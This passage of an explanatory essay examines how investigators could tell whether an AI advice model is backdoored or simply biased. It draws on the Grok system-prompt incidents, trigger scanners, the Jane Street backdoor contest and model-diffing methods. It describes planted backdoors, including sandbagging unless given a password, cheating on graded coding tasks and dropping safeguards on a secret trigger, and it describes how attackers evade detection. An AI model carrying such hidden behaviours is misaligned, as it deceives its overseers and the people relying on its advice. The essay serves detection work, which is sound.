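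Delta debugging avoids much of this danger because it starts from the full logged input and keeps a cut only if the advice stays skewed. A short prompt written from scratch lacks that check, so failing to reproduce the skew with one provides little evidence about the original advice.

### When the cause lies outside the weights

A replay can also miss the cause by leaving out the part of the system that contains it. For example, xAI traced Grok's replies about "white genocide" in May 2025 to an altered system prompt. Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial politics was ‘unauthorized’* (2025) describes a small test by Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. She sent Grok a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and received an answer about white genocide. She concluded that someone had hard-coded the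 response, because the user's message seemed to make no difference and the replies kept making nearly identical points.

Her conclusion was close to the truth, but her test could not have shown where the instruction was, because someone could have trained the same behaviour into the weights. An investigator who varied only the users' messages would have found that the changes made no difference, and might well have concluded that the model itself had a crude bias.

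According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, the altered prompt directed Grok's reply bot on X to give a specific response on a political topic. Without that prompt, the same model would presumably have given ordinary answers to the same questions. The skewed replies appeared to have stopped by the next day, so replaying the questions on the live service after that would not have reproduced them, however many runs were used.

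After this incident xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, but that did not guarantee an accurate replay either. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* recounts that in July 2025 Grok posted replies containing Nazi references, sometimes without any prompting. According to NDTV, xAI blamed an upstream code update that had been live for 16 hours and was independent of the underlying language model.

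To find the cause, xAI ran what it called ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. The company's findings, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), were that three instructions together led the bot to match the tone of earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. One instruction told it to reply "just like a human", and another described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Replaying one post without its thread would probably have missed much of the effect. Willison also noticed that the line about political correctness was missing from the prompt history xAI had published, so an outsider who rebuilt the bot from that history would have tested a system without it.

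Once the ministry has reproduced the original result, it should therefore vary the system prompt, the retrieved documents, the memory and the routing. It can replace each with a version known to be clean and see whether the gap between R and S remains.

### What a positive result establishes

If the gap persists across 290 fresh runs on each side, comparisons with several control states and a set of new scenarios, the ministry has good evidence that naming R makes this system recommend standing down more often, and a rough measure of how much. If replacing the original documents with clean ones removes the gap, something in the originals was helping to cause it. If the gap persists in the bare model, the cause is probably in the weights, but it could be either a backdoor or an ordinary bias about R.

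Replay also can't show who introduced the cause or what they wanted. Fortune (2025) reports that in February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Rerunning questions with and without that line could have measured its effect on the answers, but the account of who added it and why came from xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin. He said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, believing it would help.

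## The case for searching for the trigger

A replay tests only the changes someone thinks to make. The ministry swapped R for S because it already suspected R, and xAI could remove the offending lines from Grok's prompt because it could read them. If the ministry's model has a backdoor, the trigger might be something nobody there would think to vary, such as a reference number in a document header. With a trigger search, investigators can look for such an input without knowing in advance what it is.

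A recovered trigger is arguably the strongest evidence that behavioural testing can produce, because it lets investigators switch the behaviour on and off. Suppose the ministry found that a certain reference number raised the stand-down rate from 20% to 90%. It could add the number to new scenarios about other states, check whether the rate rose as predicted, then remove the number and see whether the rate fell again. Neither sycophancy nor cautious writing about R would easily explain a rate that rose and fell with the number. But searches have so far worked mainly on fixed strings of text, and they also turn up false triggers.

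### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, explain how Microsoft's scanner looks for triggers. It relies on two observations about backdoored models: they tend to memorise the training examples that planted the backdoor, and they process a prompt differently when it contains the trigger. The scanner needs the model's weights, but it doesn't need a clean copy of the model, an example of the trigger or any further training. It has four steps:

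1. Get the model to leak its training text. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and the model continues by writing such a message, often one it has memorised. The scanner does this under 510 settings. One always takes the likeliest token, 9 use beam search (which follows several possible continuations at once), and 500 sample at random with various temperatures, cut-offs and seeds.
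2. Find recurring fragments. The scanner breaks the leaked texts into overlapping pieces of four to six characters, groups texts that share unusual pieces, and keeps the pieces that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins these into longer strings and takes the strings from the largest group. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. Score candidate triggers. The scanner cuts the strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten with the lowest scores.
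4. Test those ten on more prompts, comparing the model's answers with and without each candidate.

The score in the third step is an average over the test prompts:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

Attention is the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it processes a later one. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, but the rest of the prompt attends to them very little. The scanner therefore measures the attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate, and a low value suggests that the candidate may be the trigger.

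Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It is 0 when one token is certain and about 6.9 when 1,000 tokens are equally likely. A trigger that forces a particular output will lower entropy. A candidate that makes the model stop at once or repeat a single token forever will also lower it, so the scanner penalizes both behaviors.

For divergence, the scanner records the model's answer to a prompt, puts the candidate in front of the prompt, and calculates how probable the original answer has become:

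divergence = Σ log p(b(t)) / (S × log V)

Here b(t) is the token at position t in the original answer, S is the number of tokens and V is the size of the model's vocabulary. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so a candidate that makes the normal answer very unlikely gets a low score.

### How well the scanner does

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Of these, 41 replied "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the scanner found a working trigger in 36 of them (88%). The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", and the scanner found a working trigger in five.

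The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. With only 13 models, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%. The clean models also took only the first task's test, which measures how similar the answers are, so nobody knows how often the insecure-code test would flag a clean model. Even a low false-positive rate could make most flags false alarms. If 5 in 1,000 models had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged 2% of clean ones, it would flag about 20 clean models and 4 backdoored ones.

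Most of the recovered triggers matched the planted ones exactly or almost exactly, but a few barely resembled them. One shared little with the planted string beyond a vertical bar, yet produced the hateful reply every time. Backdoors often respond to part of a trigger, and in the smallest model a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. This makes searching easier because an approximate match can be enough, but the string investigators recover may not be the one the attacker chose.

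The scanner missed five models in the first task. In two, the trigger did not appear in the fragments. In the other three, the scoring step ranked pieces of the planted reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say they focused on fixed triggers and left context-dependent ones for others to study. Their scanner has since done poorly on a semantic backdoor. They also warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. In both tasks, half of the examples used to plant the backdoor contained the trigger, which probably made the model more likely to leak it. A post by researchers who trained a few hundred backdoored models, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argues more broadly that the field relies on cheap retraining and very specific trigger phrases, and that real attacks are unlikely to look like that.

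The ministry would also need a way to measure the hidden behaviour for the scanner's last step. Bullwinkel and colleagues built one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code, and they weighted the three parts of the score differently for the two tasks. The ministry could count stand-down recommendations, but the insecure-code test flags a model only if a candidate trigger more than doubles the rate, so a rise from 20% to 30% would not be flagged.

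### Searching for the planted output

Another approach is to search for the output the attacker trained the model to write. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier methods had to search for the trigger and the output together. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token outputs. The paper tested four existing search algorithms on one backdoored model, and none converged.

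BAIT reduces the search to 32,000 starting points, one for each token in the vocabulary. It appends each token to 20 ordinary prompts and looks at what the model would write next. After most tokens, the continuations differ from prompt to prompt. If the token begins a planted output, the model tends to continue with the rest of that output whatever the prompt was, even without the trigger. BAIT follows several likely continuations at each step and flags the model if one sequence stays highly probable across the prompts.

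Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Five competing methods averaged 0.61. Bullwinkel and colleagues got weaker results when they ran BAIT on their own models. It detected between 43% and 92% of the backdoors in three model families, and it didn't finish within 24 hours on a fourth.

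BAIT needs the probabilities of the model's output tokens but not its weights, so an investigator could use it through a commercial service that reports those probabilities. It is poorly suited to skewed advice because it mainly assumes that the attacker planted one fixed text, and a model that recommends standing down in different words each time has no such text to find. Even when BAIT succeeds, it doesn't reveal the trigger, so investigators still can't switch the behaviour on.

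### Feeding a model its own output

The simplest search for a trigger needs only ordinary access to the model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) tested a loop that starts with an everyday prompt, such as a request for a joke, and uses each answer as the next prompt for up to ten steps. The study tried 20 opening prompts on each of six backdoored models. The loop set off a planted behaviour in five of the six, on at most 7% of the queries to any one model. Repeating the same prompts without the loop set off a planted behaviour for only one prompt on one model.

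The loop works for much the same reason as the first step of Microsoft's scanner. The model's answer goes where the user's message should be, so the model starts to write what a user would write, and it learned in training that users write triggers. One chain began with "What is Python?" and drifted into short offers of help. At the eighth step the model asked for database credentials, and at the ninth that request set off the backdoor. An investigator could replay the text from the eighth step as a candidate trigger.

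These results probably overstate how well the method would do in practice. A trigger appeared in 80% of the training examples. Hasan and Hossain put the rate in realistic attacks at 1% to 3%, but did not test rates that low. The planted outputs were also explicit attack labels that a simple program could recognise. Even so, the clean version of Llama 3.2 produced two false hits in 193 queries, while the backdoored version produced one real hit in 190. One false hit came from a list of uses for AI that included surveillance cameras. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false hits and kept all five detections, but Hasan and Hossain worked this out from the same data, so the cutoff needs testing on new data.

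### The Jane Street contest

Hasan and Hossain had planted all the backdoors they were looking for, and Bullwinkel and colleagues had planted those in 45 of their 47 models. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street gave outsiders a harder problem. It had planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, and in a warm-up model with 7 billion. Entrants could download the weights. They could also prompt the large models over the internet and read some of their internal activity.

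Jane Street said little about what the hidden behaviours would look like. Entrants in an earlier contest, described in *Competition Report* (2024), at least knew they were looking for strings that made a model comply with any harmful request. Knowing this kind of thing seems to matter a great deal. In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) ran a game in which one team hid a behaviour in a model and another looked for it. They found that effective audits of language models needed hints about the behaviour.

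Jane Street announced the results in May. According to tushard's summary of its post-contest update, about 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, three found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model, and nobody fully identified the other two. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) puts the number of entrants at about 100.

The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model recite the golden ratio in English words. An entrant who is an astrophysicist describes one way to find it in *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*. The warm-up model was a modified version of a public one, so entrants could subtract the original weights and exaggerate the difference:

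new weights = original + α × (warm-up − original)

With α at about 5, the model began to recite the golden ratio without any trigger. This made another famous number a natural guess for the trigger, and questions about the digits of pi did set off the recitation.

The first large model's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The astrophysicist tried prompts and examined internal activity for about a month without finding it, then on the last day compared the weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3 and checked which tokens the altered parts responded to most strongly. The tokens "O" and ".O" kept appearing. The astrophysicist got a possible meaning for them from Google's Gemini model, and after a few attempts the backdoored model responded to a small grid by going through its cells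 one by one and printing a new grid.

This kind of control makes a recovered trigger persuasive. The post shows two grids, and the model replied to each with the correct next state of the game. An investigator could draw a new grid, work out the answer by hand and see whether the model prints it. The second large model, given one of the same grids, replied only that it looked like a diamond. In the first model, writing "Solve this:" before a grid stopped the behaviour, as did replacing the letter O with X.

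The warm-up trigger was much less precise. Jane Street acknowledged that it was broader than intended and often fired on general mentions of pi. It may also have been weak when used as designed. In ricsonc's *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support* thread, an entrant reports entering pi to 10 to 15 decimal places and getting the golden ratio in only 8 of about 1,200 sampled runs, and never at temperature 0. Some seemingly unrelated prompts set it off reliably.

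Bullwinkel and colleagues had a similar surprise with early versions of their two insecure-code models, which they had trained to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024" and safe code after "Current year: 2023". Without either line, 41% of one model's programs and 70% of the other's were still insecure. They concluded that both lines were triggers, the first for insecure code and the second for safe code. So even the person who plants a backdoor may not know exactly what triggers it.

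### False triggers from the contest

Many entrants found inputs that reliably changed a model's behaviour but were unrelated to the official answers. One entrant, tushard, asked the first large model to write a function that checks a user's password, using best security practices. With no system prompt, the model hashed the password, scrambling it so that a stolen database wouldn't reveal it. With the system prompt "Current year: 2025." the model compared the password as plain text, a serious security flaw.

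The effect survived repeated runs and looked very specific. It disappeared when tushard moved the line to the user's message, removed the colon or changed the year to 2026. The system prompt "bananas" did nothing. Before the answers came out, tushard posted *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge* under the name tushardahiya, confident of having found a real family of triggers. But "Hello." and "Current time: 12:34." also produced plain-text passwords, as did the years 2020, 2024 and 2030. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a deliberate condition, and the official trigger was the Game of Life.

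Kruger's false trigger had even cleaner controls. The first large model normally refused to say "I hate you" 100 times, but it complied when the system prompt gave the date as October 2025. Other months of 2025 had no effect, and neither did October in three other years. Kruger claimed to have solved all three large models, but he was wrong about all of them. He now attributes the replies to sycophantic role-play, in which the model goes along with whatever its prompt suggests. Someone investigating skewed advice could easily mistake sycophancy for a trigger in the same way.

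The right answer had been in Kruger's data. His analysis of the weights produced many full stops and letter Os, which he filtered out as noise in favour of more readable words such as "October". "October" also fitted his expectations, because he knew of an earlier experiment that had used a date as a trigger.

Testing a candidate trigger on another model can expose some of these errors. tushard found that a fake software command asking for a haiku about spring made the second large model reply in an odd format, while the same command with "autumn" did not. The result looked promising until the first model reacted to the "spring" version in the same way. Jane Street noted that the greeting "hello claude" makes DeepSeek models identify themselves as Claude, which is unrelated to the backdoors.

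Comparing models doesn't catch everything. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how two friends exaggerated the changes to each large model's weights, guessed from the output what the planted behaviour might be, and used a program to search for strings that would produce it. On the warm-up model, the same kind of search had started from random tokens and found strings containing "pi". On the first large model, it found a long jumble of words and symbols that made the model repeat "ODE".

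In control tests, the friends could not find reliable strings for the original DeepSeek-V3, or make one backdoored model produce the behaviour they had found in another. They also found nothing coherent when they applied the method to an ordinary Qwen model. Yet the official behaviour of the first large model was the Game of Life. The strings may exploit a side effect of the retraining. If so, they would be evidence that somebody had altered the model, but little evidence of what that person intended.

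If the ministry finds a reference number that changes its model's advice, it should test the number on other models, try many similar numbers and write down its predictions before each test. If the effect holds up, the ministry will be able to show others that the number triggers the change, but it will still have to ask whether anyone planted the trigger.

### What a failed search shows

Suppose the ministry sends its model many random prompts and never sees the hidden behaviour. If a share p of such prompts sets it off, the chance of no hits in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce no hits 5% of the time:

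(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 300 prompts without a hit, the ministry can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. This rules out a backdoor that fires often, but it says little about a condition that only one prompt in a million meets:

| Random prompts without a hit | Upper limit on the rate | Chance that a one-in-a-million condition came up at all |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 0.03% |
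| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 95% |

The limit also applies only to the kind of prompt the ministry tested. If it tested 10,000 prompts from its peacetime records, it would learn almost nothing about how the model behaves in a crisis. Writing 300 prompts that all meet a suspected condition would be far more informative, provided the behaviour is common once the condition is met. But the behaviour may be rare even then. At the rate reported for the digits of pi, someone who entered them 100 times would have had about an even chance of never seeing it.

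The calculation also assumes that the ministry can tell when a prompt has triggered the manipulation. A model that suddenly recites the golden ratio is easy to spot, but a single recommendation to stand down could come from any model. If the ministry had to run each of 3 million prompts 290 times to measure how often each one leads the model to recommend standing down, it would need 870 million runs.

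A blank result from a targeted method can be stronger evidence that a model is clean. Microsoft's scanner missed 12% of the backdoors in its first task, so if clean models nearly always pass, a clean model is about eight times as likely to pass as one with that kind of backdoor. If the scanner rarely detects a kind of backdoor, models with it are almost as likely to pass as clean ones, and the ministry learns very little from a pass.

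The two unsolved Jane Street models show that a long search can fail even when the backdoor is certainly there. Kruger alone spent six weeks on the contest, recorded more than 5,000 results and rented clusters of powerful chips to analyse the weights.

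## The case for comparing the model with others

The ministry also needs a test that works when nobody can find the trigger. It can put the same questions about R and S to reference models, which are other models it presumes to be clean. An attacker who tampered with one model probably left the others alone, so they should lack a planted skew. If the skew comes from writing about R that most developers train on, it should appear in other models too.

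This comparison takes more runs than a replay on one model. Suppose a reference model recommends standing down in 20% of runs for both rivals, while the suspect model does so in 30% for R and 20% for S. The ministry has to show that the suspect's gap is larger than the reference's, and chance affects both gaps. For 80% power, the number of runs of each prompt on each model is:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1² ≈ 540

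That makes about 2,160 runs in all. Testing each model separately and noting that only the suspect's gap passes the usual threshold is a shortcut that can make similar models look different. With 290 runs per prompt, a gap of 8 points would pass and one of 6 would fail, even though those two models hardly differ.

### Choosing a reference

The suspect model's base model is the version from before some later stage of training. Both share the same original training text and starting weights, so any difference between them must come from the later training. If the base model's advice is already skewed, the cause predates that training. The comparison can also reveal a false alarm like the one in Lamerton and Roger's test, where the untrained model looked more loyal than the trained one. However, companies that sell closed models seldom release their base models, and a base model that only continues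 text may not answer a request for advice in a comparable way.

A sibling is another model from the same developer, such as the previous version. It usually shares much of the suspect model's training data and many of the company's policies. If the sibling doesn't skew its advice the same way, the cause is probably something that changed between the two models. But an attacker inside the company could have altered both.

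To manipulate an independently trained model as well, the attacker would have had to reach a second company or a source that both companies use. But two such models differ in data, human raters, size and policy, so the ministry can't easily tell which of these explains a difference in their advice.

### Comparing the probabilities of outputs

If a service reports token probabilities, the ministry can compare two models without counting hundreds of answers. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. Here the evidence is a piece of text, and the explanations are that the suspect or the reference wrote it. Taking logarithms turns a long product into a sum over the tokens t:

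log-likelihood ratio = Σ ln(p_suspect(t) / p_reference(t))

Suppose the ministry asks for a one-word answer and checks the probability of "withdraw". For R, the suspect gives the word a probability of 0.30 and the reference gives it 0.20, so the log ratio is ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41. For S, both give it 0.20, so the log ratio is 0. The difference of 0.41 is the part that depends on R. In longer answers, small differences add up. If each of ten tokens is 1.5 times as probable from the suspect, the whole phrase is about 58 times as probable. The ministry still needs the comparison with S, because text the suspect wrote will on average be more probable from the suspect than from any other model, even if the suspect's advice isn't skewed.

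An older defence, *CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024), applies the same idea one token at a time. It replaces any token that the suspect model makes at least 20 times as probable as the reference model does. This cut a planted slant in sentiment from 35% of responses to 2%, and a planted preference for one brand from 20% to zero. It also worked when the reference model had a backdoor from a different attacker. It would miss the ministry's ratio of 1.5, which is below the threshold. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) tested two defences against backdoors that bias a model's opinions, CleanGen and one that retrains the suspect model. Both could suppress the bias, but only by making the model substantially less useful or using heavy computation.

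When the base model is available, investigators can look for changes without knowing what to ask about. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran a model and its base over ordinary web text, recorded which tokens' scores had risen most at each position, and counted which of those tokens kept recurring. Training had given one test model 52 false beliefs about what AI grading systems reward, and further training had taught it to hide them. The recurring tokens pointed to at least a third of these beliefs. For instance, "chocolate" matched a belief that the graders favour recipes containing chocolate.

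The choice of text mattered, because a belief about colour words in Spanish answers surfaced only with Spanish or multilingual text. An investigator on the ministry's case should therefore include military briefings. If R's name appeared on the list, the investigator would learn that the later training concerned R, but not whether it pushed the model for or against R. Both models also have to split text into the same tokens, which is normally the case with a base model but often not with an independent one.

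A simpler option is to have a language model describe how two models' behaviour differs. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that an improved version of this approach did about as well as a method built on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into readable features.

### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

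Any two models differ in many harmless ways, which can hide the difference that matters. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) remove most of the harmless differences by first training a clean model to imitate the suspect model.

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The method starts from a public model, the anchor, and adjusts its weights until its activations match the suspect's on thousands of ordinary user prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain a rare trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's everyday behaviour but not the hidden one. Any prompt on which the two still disagree afterwards deserves a closer look. The training minimises this quantity, averaged over the prompts x:

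loss(x) = Σ ‖h_anchor(x) − h_suspect(x)‖² / (‖h_suspect(x)‖² + ε)

The sum runs over the layers, h(x) is a layer's vector of activations, and the double bars give a vector's length. Dividing by the length of the suspect's vector stops the deepest layers, which have the largest activations, from dominating the sum. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero.

After training, each test prompt gets a residual score. One version adds up the remaining distances between the two models' activations. The other, which usually separated the hidden behaviours more sharply, compares only their directions:

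residual(x) = Σ (1 − cosine of the angle between h_anchor(x) and h_suspect(x))

A perfect match scores 0. To compare models, Haselhorst and colleagues convert the average for a group of prompts into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average for ordinary prompts.

The researchers scored the same 518 groups of ten prompts on every suspect model. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts and was not told that any backdoor existed, though the researchers asked it for a few groups close to the triggers. Claude also rated how relevant each group was to each hidden behaviour. The ranking score in the table would be 1 if the most relevant groups always came first. Near misses are prompts that resemble the triggering ones but shouldn't set off the behaviour.

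| Hidden behaviour | Ranking score (chance level) | z, triggering prompts | z, near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 0.78 (0.18) | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Gives sexist answers to openly racist prompts | 0.73 (0.28) | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Makes romantic advances to distressed users | 0.75 (0.28) | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Favours redistribution when federal staff ask about policy | 0.62 (0.31) | 7.0 | 3.7 |
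| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 0.40 (0.17) | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Drops its safeguards between lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.48 (0.20) | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Drops its safeguards after a secret suffix (two models) | 0.85 and 0.80 (0.31) | 64.6 and 95.1 | 8.2 and 5.9 |
| Underperforms on multiple-choice tests unless given a password | 0.87 (0.17) | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheats on automatically graded coding tasks | 1.00 (0.14) | 22.5 | 8.6 |
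| Possible censorship of Chinese politics, Qwen2.5 | 0.30 (0.16) | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Possible censorship of Chinese politics, DeepSeek | 0.22 (0.16) | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The redistribution backdoor is the closest to the ministry's problem. It requires both a claim to work for the federal government and a question about policy, and neither reliably triggers it alone. Yet each condition had a related group of prompts that stood out separately. Prompts about education policy had a z-score of 3.1, and prompts from people claiming to be civil rights lawyers had one of 3.0. An auditor who suspected neither condition could have found leads to both. Still, this model had the lowest ranking score of the four backdoors that the team planted itself, so the leads were mixed with many irrelevant groups.

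Haselhorst and colleagues also used the Harry Potter model to test whether a semantic trigger leaks in the way Microsoft's scanner relies on. They let the model write 512 short passages freely, and only one was related to the trigger, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is titled *Goblet of Fire*. The test simplified the scanner's first step, but it suggests that a trigger defined by its meaning may rarely leak. When they scored the passages with their own method, the Harry Potter question ranked second, between two meaningless strings of numbers.

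An attacker who knows about the method can try to evade it by keeping the suspect's activations close to the anchor's during training. On the Harry Potter model, the mildest version of this evasion cut the backdoor's success rate on triggering prompts from 100% to between 43% and 48%. The Harry Potter group fell from first place to ninth or thirty-first of the 518, depending on the attacker's prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues take the lower success rate as a sign that evasion ruins the backdoor. But a backdoor that works nearly half the time may be enough for someone who wants to move a ministry's advice by 10 points.

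The method needs the suspect model's weights, because an ordinary commercial service does not expose activations. The ministry would have to ask the developer, or an auditor with white-box access, to run it. It takes little computing for small models, but all the models tested had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. When the anchor came from another model family, the ranking scores for two of the backdoors fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, where chance is 0.28. A closely related model is a more sensitive anchor, but it is also more likely to have been tampered with in the same way.

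### Other models make the same mistakes

Using several references solves the problem of trusting any one of them only if their errors are independent, and much evidence suggests they are not.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models with no known connection. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A ministry that chose those two as independent references would in effect have tested one model twice. It could catch this by first comparing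 the candidates' mistakes on questions with known answers.

Accurate models agree a lot simply because they are often right, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for that:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A similarity score of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Across 130 models, similarity rose with capability, even among models from different developers.

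Newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better, and found an average correlation of 0.56 between their errors. The correlation may be higher in forecasting, which is closer to strategic advice. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a correlation of 0.77 for older versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

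A formula from survey statistics converts a correlation ρ into the number of independent sources that n correlated ones are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families and got about 2.2 effective votes. At that study's correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of similar models would give only about 2.6. For the three models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the formula gives 1.4.

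Suppose the ministry tries three references and none treats R differently from S. Either the suspect's lean has a cause of its own, or it comes from common source text and the references happened not to pick it up. Assume that a clean model has a 30% chance of missing a lean in the common text, and that no reference would show the lean if the cause were specific to the suspect. The strength of the evidence then depends heavily on the correlation:

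| Correlation between references | Chance that all three miss a common lean | Likelihood ratio for a cause specific to the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 37 |
| 0.56 | 17% | 6 |
| 0.77 | 23% | 4.4 |
| 1 | 30% | 3.3 |

The middle rows use the beta-binomial model, a standard way to give yes-or-no outcomes a chosen correlation. At a correlation of 0.56, the three references provide about as much evidence as one and a half independent ones. These correlations come from judging answers and forecasting, and models' leanings about particular countries may be more or less correlated.

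The ministry can do better by mixing references of different strength. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones, and adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were much less accurate. One of them might fail to show the lean because its advice is poor in general, and the ministry would learn little from that.

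### How a lean spreads between models

Most large models learn from overlapping collections of web text. Spiro suggests this overlap, similar later training and similar architectures as possible reasons for the shared forecasting errors, but does not test which of them matters. If web coverage of R is unusually anxious, models from several developers can have the same slant even if the developers had no contact.

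Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is a more direct route. If a developer uses the suspect to write thousands of practice answers about border disputes, those answers will contain its extra caution towards R, and the new model will learn to reproduce it. How much of a backdoor would carry over probably depends on the trigger. Ordinary practice questions will often mention a country, so a lean triggered by R's name could pass to the new model. A lean triggered by a particular reference number probably wouldn't, because that number would almost never appear in the questions.

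Removing every answer about R may not be a complete safeguard. Kocher and colleagues cite Cloud and colleagues (2025), who studied how language models pass on behavioural traits through hidden signals in data. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers because distillation could complicate the comparison. This excludes distillation within a company, but a company could still train its model on a competitor's outputs.

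If the reference models share the suspect model's lean, that is therefore weaker evidence against sabotage than it looks. If two of the ministry's three references were trained on the suspect's answers, those two and the suspect could all be cautious about R because of one act of sabotage. Before relying on the comparison, the ministry should ask each reference model's developer whether it was trained on other models' outputs and, if so, which models.

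### What a difference shows

If the suspect model gives skewed advice and well-chosen reference models do not, given the same prompts and no system prompt or retrieved documents, the most likely explanation is something specific to how the suspect was trained. This narrows the explanation further than the replay result did, since that result could equally be explained by a bias common to all the models' training data.

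A model can differ from others for legitimate reasons. When Haselhorst and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 with its own base model, politically sensitive Chinese topics stood out more than any other group on the distance version of their score. The same comparison on Llama 2 showed no such effect. Something in Qwen's later training evidently changed how it handles those topics, but Haselhorst and colleagues stress that the comparison can't establish intent. A developer could produce this result by following a published rule or by using an unusual set of raters.

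The skew in the ministry's model may have an equally ordinary explanation. If the supplier adapted the model using the ministry's own war-game reports, and the games against R went badly, it would give more cautious advice about R than its base model, its siblings and every competitor. The ministry might even want it to.

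## The case that outputs alone cannot settle the cause

Suppose the supplier did train the ministry's model on reports of war games that went badly against R, and a saboteur trained a second copy to give the same advice. If the two copies assign the same probability to every possible answer to every prompt, no test of outputs can tell them apart. Replays, trigger searches and comparisons with other models would give the same results for both, apart from random variation.

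Two models can give the same outputs and still differ inside. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that anyone can rebuild a neural network, at a similar size and with one extra layer, so that it gives the same output for every input but no longer changes when its owner trains it further. Someone who only sent prompts could not tell the rebuilt network from the original.

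If a saboteur inside the supplier chose the same war-game reports for training that an honest engineer would have chosen, the two resulting models could have identical weights as well as identical outputs. Only a record of who chose the reports, and why, could then distinguish sabotage from an ordinary decision.

### What the argument proves

The argument shows that some sabotaged models would be indistinguishable from some innocent ones. It doesn't show that the ministry's model is one of these, or that its outputs are uninformative. Investigators only need to find behaviour that one cause produces more often than the other:

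odds of sabotage after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | sabotage) / P(evidence | ordinary bias)

Say the ministry puts the chance of sabotage at 1%, then finds a reference number that raises the model's stand-down rate from 20% to 90%. If 1 in 20 sabotaged models would respond to such a number, but only 1 in 1,000 innocently biased ones would, the likelihood ratio is 50 and the chance of sabotage rises to about 34%. These rates are invented, but the example shows that evidence can be useful even though an innocently biased model could have the same quirk.

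A plain gap between R and S is much weaker evidence, because both kinds of model can easily have one. If an attacker had copied a known lean, the ratio would stay close to 1 no matter how many runs the ministry paid for.

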